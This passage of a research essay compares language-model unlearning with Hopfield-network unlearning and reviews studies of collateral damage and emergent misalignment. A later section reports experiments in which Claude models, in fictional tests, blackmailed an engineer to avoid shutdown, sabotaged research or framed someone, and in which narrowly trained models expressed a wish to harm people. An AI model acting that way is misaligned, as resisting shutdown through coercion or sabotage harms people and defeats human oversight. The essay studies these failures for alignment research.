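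| RMU | Scrambles internal activity on biology and holds it steady on other texts | About 4 times lower |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | Moves the weights away from their old values while training on other texts | About 1.3 times lower |

The last column shows the comparison with the model that had no masked training. The evidence is clearest for Weighted Gradient Ascent, where the models fell into the same two clusters as before. For Weight Divergence Regularization, the margins of error overlap, so that result alone would not be convincing. With RMU, the model with 20% masked training was an exception, because it did about as well as the least entangled models although its biology knowledge was still thoroughly entangled with the rest. Overall, RMU did about a hundred times less damage than Weight Divergence Regularization, so the choice of method can matter far more than a fourfold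 difference due to entanglement.

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone. They changed how the models trained, which may have altered other properties too. An obvious candidate is where knowledge is stored, because the masking technique was designed to concentrate a subject in a few weights. Concentrated knowledge might be easier to remove even if it were just as entangled with other knowledge. The experiment does rule out differences in the texts or the unlearning method as explanations, which earlier work could not, and it is the most direct evidence so far that entanglement contributes to collateral damage.

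Unlearning harmed subjects close to biology, such as medicine and chemistry, more than distant ones, as one would expect from a Hopfield network. But the unlearning methods trained the model on the distant subjects to protect them and never on the close ones, so the difference could come from closeness, lack of protection, or both.

### How far the damage spreads

An experiment without any such protection shows the effect of distance more clearly. In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subjects and built ten sets of 50 texts to forget from each subject, 100 sets in all. They removed each set separately from two open models. One of their three methods, plain gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the unwanted texts, which makes it the closest match to the 1983 unlearning procedure.

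They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step. In Llama-3.1-8B, gradient ascent had these average effects:

| Texts | Increase in perplexity | Quiz accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| The texts to forget | 5.20 times | 61.4% to 52.1% |
| Other texts on the same subject | 3.80 times | 57.9% to 54.3% |
| Texts on other subjects | 2.42 times | 59.0% to 56.2% |

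The damage was therefore smaller for texts further in meaning from the target, but it still affected texts on other subjects. The order of damage across texts was the same for both models and all three methods. The two gentler methods did much less damage to other texts, partly because they removed less: they raised perplexity on the target by no more than 1.65 times.

In a Hopfield network, damage would fall off much more steeply for unrelated material. Su and colleagues compare damage on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the averages above put the damage on other subjects at about 54% of the damage on the target. Under the Hopfield network's square rule, that would require an overlap of about 0.73. Two unrelated subjects can hardly share that many facts, but texts about them do share English grammar and an encyclopedic style, and perplexity is measured over every word. Much of the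 damage from gradient ascent may therefore have been to the model's general ability to write such text.

The quiz measures lost facts better. Accuracy fell by 9.3 percentage points on the target, 3.6 on the same subject and 2.9 on other subjects. By this measure the damage was more concentrated on the target, but among the texts the model was supposed to remember, sharing the target's subject made little difference.

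Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before doing any unlearning. For gradient ascent on Llama, their regression models explained 75% to 82% of the variation in damage on subjects left out of the fitting, and 57% to 71% on another subject held back entirely. The most useful predictors were relations between the texts to forget and the test texts, such as similarity in meaning, vocabulary and length. This supports the prediction that unlearning does more damage on texts that resemble the ones to forget. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because two texts can resemble each other without the network storing them in shared structure.

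### Well-connected facts

Entanglement might also affect whether unlearning removes the target knowledge. In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) asked four language models about Harry Potter and US senators, before and after unlearning. They measured entanglement from the source texts rather than from the models. They linked people, places and things that appear together, then gave each question a higher score the more of these it names and the closer they are to the central figures.

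| When the questions were asked | Correlation between a question's score and correct recall |
|---|---|
| Before unlearning | +0.39 to +0.51 |
| After training the model to give generic answers instead | +0.16 to +0.33 |
| After gradient ascent, with a penalty for changing other answers | −0.25 to −0.14 |

Well-connected facts were easier to recall before unlearning. They also survived more often than other facts when unlearning overwrote the answers, but less often under gradient ascent, in all eight combinations of model and subject. The researchers suggest that a well-connected fact shares weights with many of the other facts being removed, so removing each of them damages it again.

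The arithmetic of a Hopfield network leads to the same expectation. If a designer unlearns a group of patterns one by one, a pattern that overlaps with many of the others loses support at nearly every step, while an isolated one loses support only when it is unlearned itself. So the analogy fits gradient ascent, which reverses learning, better than it fits overwriting. The effect is small, however, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in recall.

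To test for a causal effect, the researchers rewrote questions to name more of the connected people and things while still asking for the same fact. This raised correct recall from 11% to 69% after overwriting but lowered it from 13% to 4% after gradient ascent. Rewriting other questions to name fewer of them lowered recall after overwriting and raised it after gradient ascent.

The researchers regard this as their central evidence that unlearning acts on the structure of the knowledge. But the rewriting changed only the question. An extra name is also a hint, and hints could explain the improvement after overwriting, since an associative memory also recalls better from a fuller cue. The fall after gradient ascent is harder to explain this way. Perhaps a question full of Harry Potter names looks more like the texts the model was trained to fail on.

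### Changing what a model does

All these experiments removed knowledge, but habits are closer to goals. A model with a bad habit could often do the right thing but does something else, unlike a model that can't answer a question about cells because it has lost its knowledge of biology. Habits can also interfere with one another. *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning one narrow safety behaviour can weaken others, especially those whose concepts overlap with it inside the model.

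*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to remove a more serious habit. In fictional tests, Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in these three tests.

| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Rate of misbehaviour |
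|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas much like the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with replies that discuss values and ethics | About 30 million | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

The plain examples had only a small effect, which surprised the researchers because every example showed an AI turning down an opportunity much like those in the tests. Replies that also discussed the ethics of the choice worked far better. In the advice set, the user has the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. These conversations are quite unlike the tests, but they achieved as much as the largest set of dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth of the text.

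More importantly, training on dilemmas like those in the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best on the audits' overall measure of misaligned behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test can therefore hide a problem without solving it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose training included such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. That comparison is less informative than the experiments because the two models differ in many other ways.

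The advice format was not enough by itself. In the last step of preparing the advice, a model rewrote each reply to fit Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers left out this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

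Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about how the models were meant to behave, before the usual training on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples could end up with different values if the earlier documents differed.

### A gap in training

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the bad conduct probably did not come mainly from a reward that accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats, without tools that let the model act. They think that in the tests, where it did have tools, the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

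This explanation is closer to CoinRun than to an overfull memory, although Kutasov and colleagues don't make the comparison. While safety training consisted of chats, "behave well" and "behave well in chats" fitted it equally well, much as two goals both fitted the CoinRun levels. More varied training helped here too. When the researchers added tool descriptions to the chats, performance on the tests improved somewhat faster, even though the tools were useless for the tasks.

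The sample transcripts also suggest that the successful training changed the model's choices without removing specific facts it knew. Before this training, a model might reason that shutdown would prevent it from achieving its assigned purpose, and so choose blackmail. After the training on advice, the model still listed blackmail as its first option, but worked out what it would involve and rejected it as unethical. Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what drives a model, but a model that had forgotten about blackmail could not have written this.

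Targeted training can generalize more widely than it did in the plain-example experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For each failure, the agents had to improve scores on several benchmarks at once, which may have kept them from tailoring their methods to a single test.

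Developers can't yet rely on such results. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for an Anthropic team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. The TIME article *Scientists Are Finding New Ways to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth, 2026) reports a promising technique that discourages cheating by changing the training.

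### Looking for a better minimum

Narrow training can also spread bad habits, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. After training on insecure code, for example, some models began to express a wish to harm people. One could picture such a model as stuck in a poor minimum, like an associative memory in a mixture state. A strong perturbation might then move it to a better minimum, where it would still give the bad answers it was trained on but behave well elsewhere.

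Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried roughly this in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They trained a 32-billion-weight model on risky financial advice many times, varying how the size of the weight changes rose and fell during training. Large changes late in training can push the weights out of a shallow minimum. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one run had learned the financial advice better yet behaved better on general questions. The differences were small and shrank as they added more test questions, as differences due to chance would.

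The search covered one model and one set of bad advice, so it doesn't rule out a better minimum. Zhang and colleagues cite Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model can learn narrow misconduct but that broad misconduct is easier to reach and more stable. Zhang and colleagues also note that their own runs may have ended in one minimum or in several with the same problem.

Even so, the misaligned models are poorly described as trapped in a spurious attractor. A network in a mixture state has failed to reach a deeper minimum, but the misaligned models had not failed in that way. In most cases, the better a model had learned the narrow task, the worse it behaved in general. Also, the minima in training are settings of the weights, whereas attractors in an associative memory are states of the running network.

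Another of their results fits the analogy better. The more a general question's internal activity resembled that of the training questions before the narrow training, the more similarly the training tended to shift both. Bad habits may therefore spread along shared structure, much as collateral damage does, but this evidence is a correlation. Forgetting may also play a part. Training models on the highest-rated answers from a chemistry forum also caused some broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-rated answers did. Good chemistry answers don't obviously teach bad conduct, so the new training may have weakened the earlier safety training.

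### What removing a goal would require

As the analogy suggests, shared structure makes knowledge harder to remove without other damage, and the experiment with six models is stronger evidence for this than a correlation would be. But that experiment tested knowledge of biology, and the other two unlearning studies tested facts from Wikipedia articles and the Harry Potter books. Facts do not direct behaviour. The studies of safety training and emergent misalignment are closer to the subject of goals because they examined behaviours such as refusing a request, giving bad advice and blackmailing someone, though none of them establishes that the model had a goal.

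The blackmail tests come closest, because blackmail in the scenario is a way to prevent shutdown. However, part of the goal came from the prompt, which gave the model a purpose to serve. The changed-consequences test would compare the original scenario with two variants. In the first, the scenario makes clear that the threat cannot stop the shutdown. In the second, a harmless-looking step could stop it. A model with the goal of staying in operation would drop the blackmail in the first variant and take the harmless-looking step in the second. A model that was continuing a dramatic story might blackmail the engineer in both.

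The same test could show what the extra training achieved. If the training removed only the habit of blackmail and left a goal of survival in place, the model should look for other ways to avoid shutdown. The plain dilemma training did not improve results on separate audits. That is consistent with the goal remaining, but also with the simpler explanation that the model had learned how to behave in one type of scenario.

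These results also don't show that a proxy goal is stored in one place from which it could be removed. In the six-model experiment, biology became more separable because the researchers had designed the training to separate it from the start. The blackmail habit became rarer after training on advice, stories and documents about the constitution, which suggests that it depended on how the model understood its role in many situations. The network could still contain a compact goal, because none of these experiments searched for one. A researcher could adapt the masking technique to train several models with the same known proxy goal, entangled to different degrees with their useful skills, and then test whether the degree of entanglement affects how easily unlearning removes the goal.

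Unlearning in language models differs most from the 1983 procedure in how it finds its target. The random starts used in that procedure have no known counterpart in language models. Weight Divergence Regularization comes closest, since it requires a list of only the knowledge to keep and disturbs everything else. But someone still has to write that list, and Wybitul and colleagues used their biology texts to decide when to stop. People also chose the failures and benchmarks for Chen and colleagues' AI agents, although the agents chose their own methods.

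One could imitate the random starts by giving a language model random prompts and training it against its most frequent behaviour. But a well-trained assistant usually answers helpfully, so this would mostly damage behaviour that its developers want. A rare and unwanted goal might hardly appear in the sample, and nothing suggests that it would have less support in the weights than the model's good habits. Developers would have to know about the goal before they could train against it specifically.
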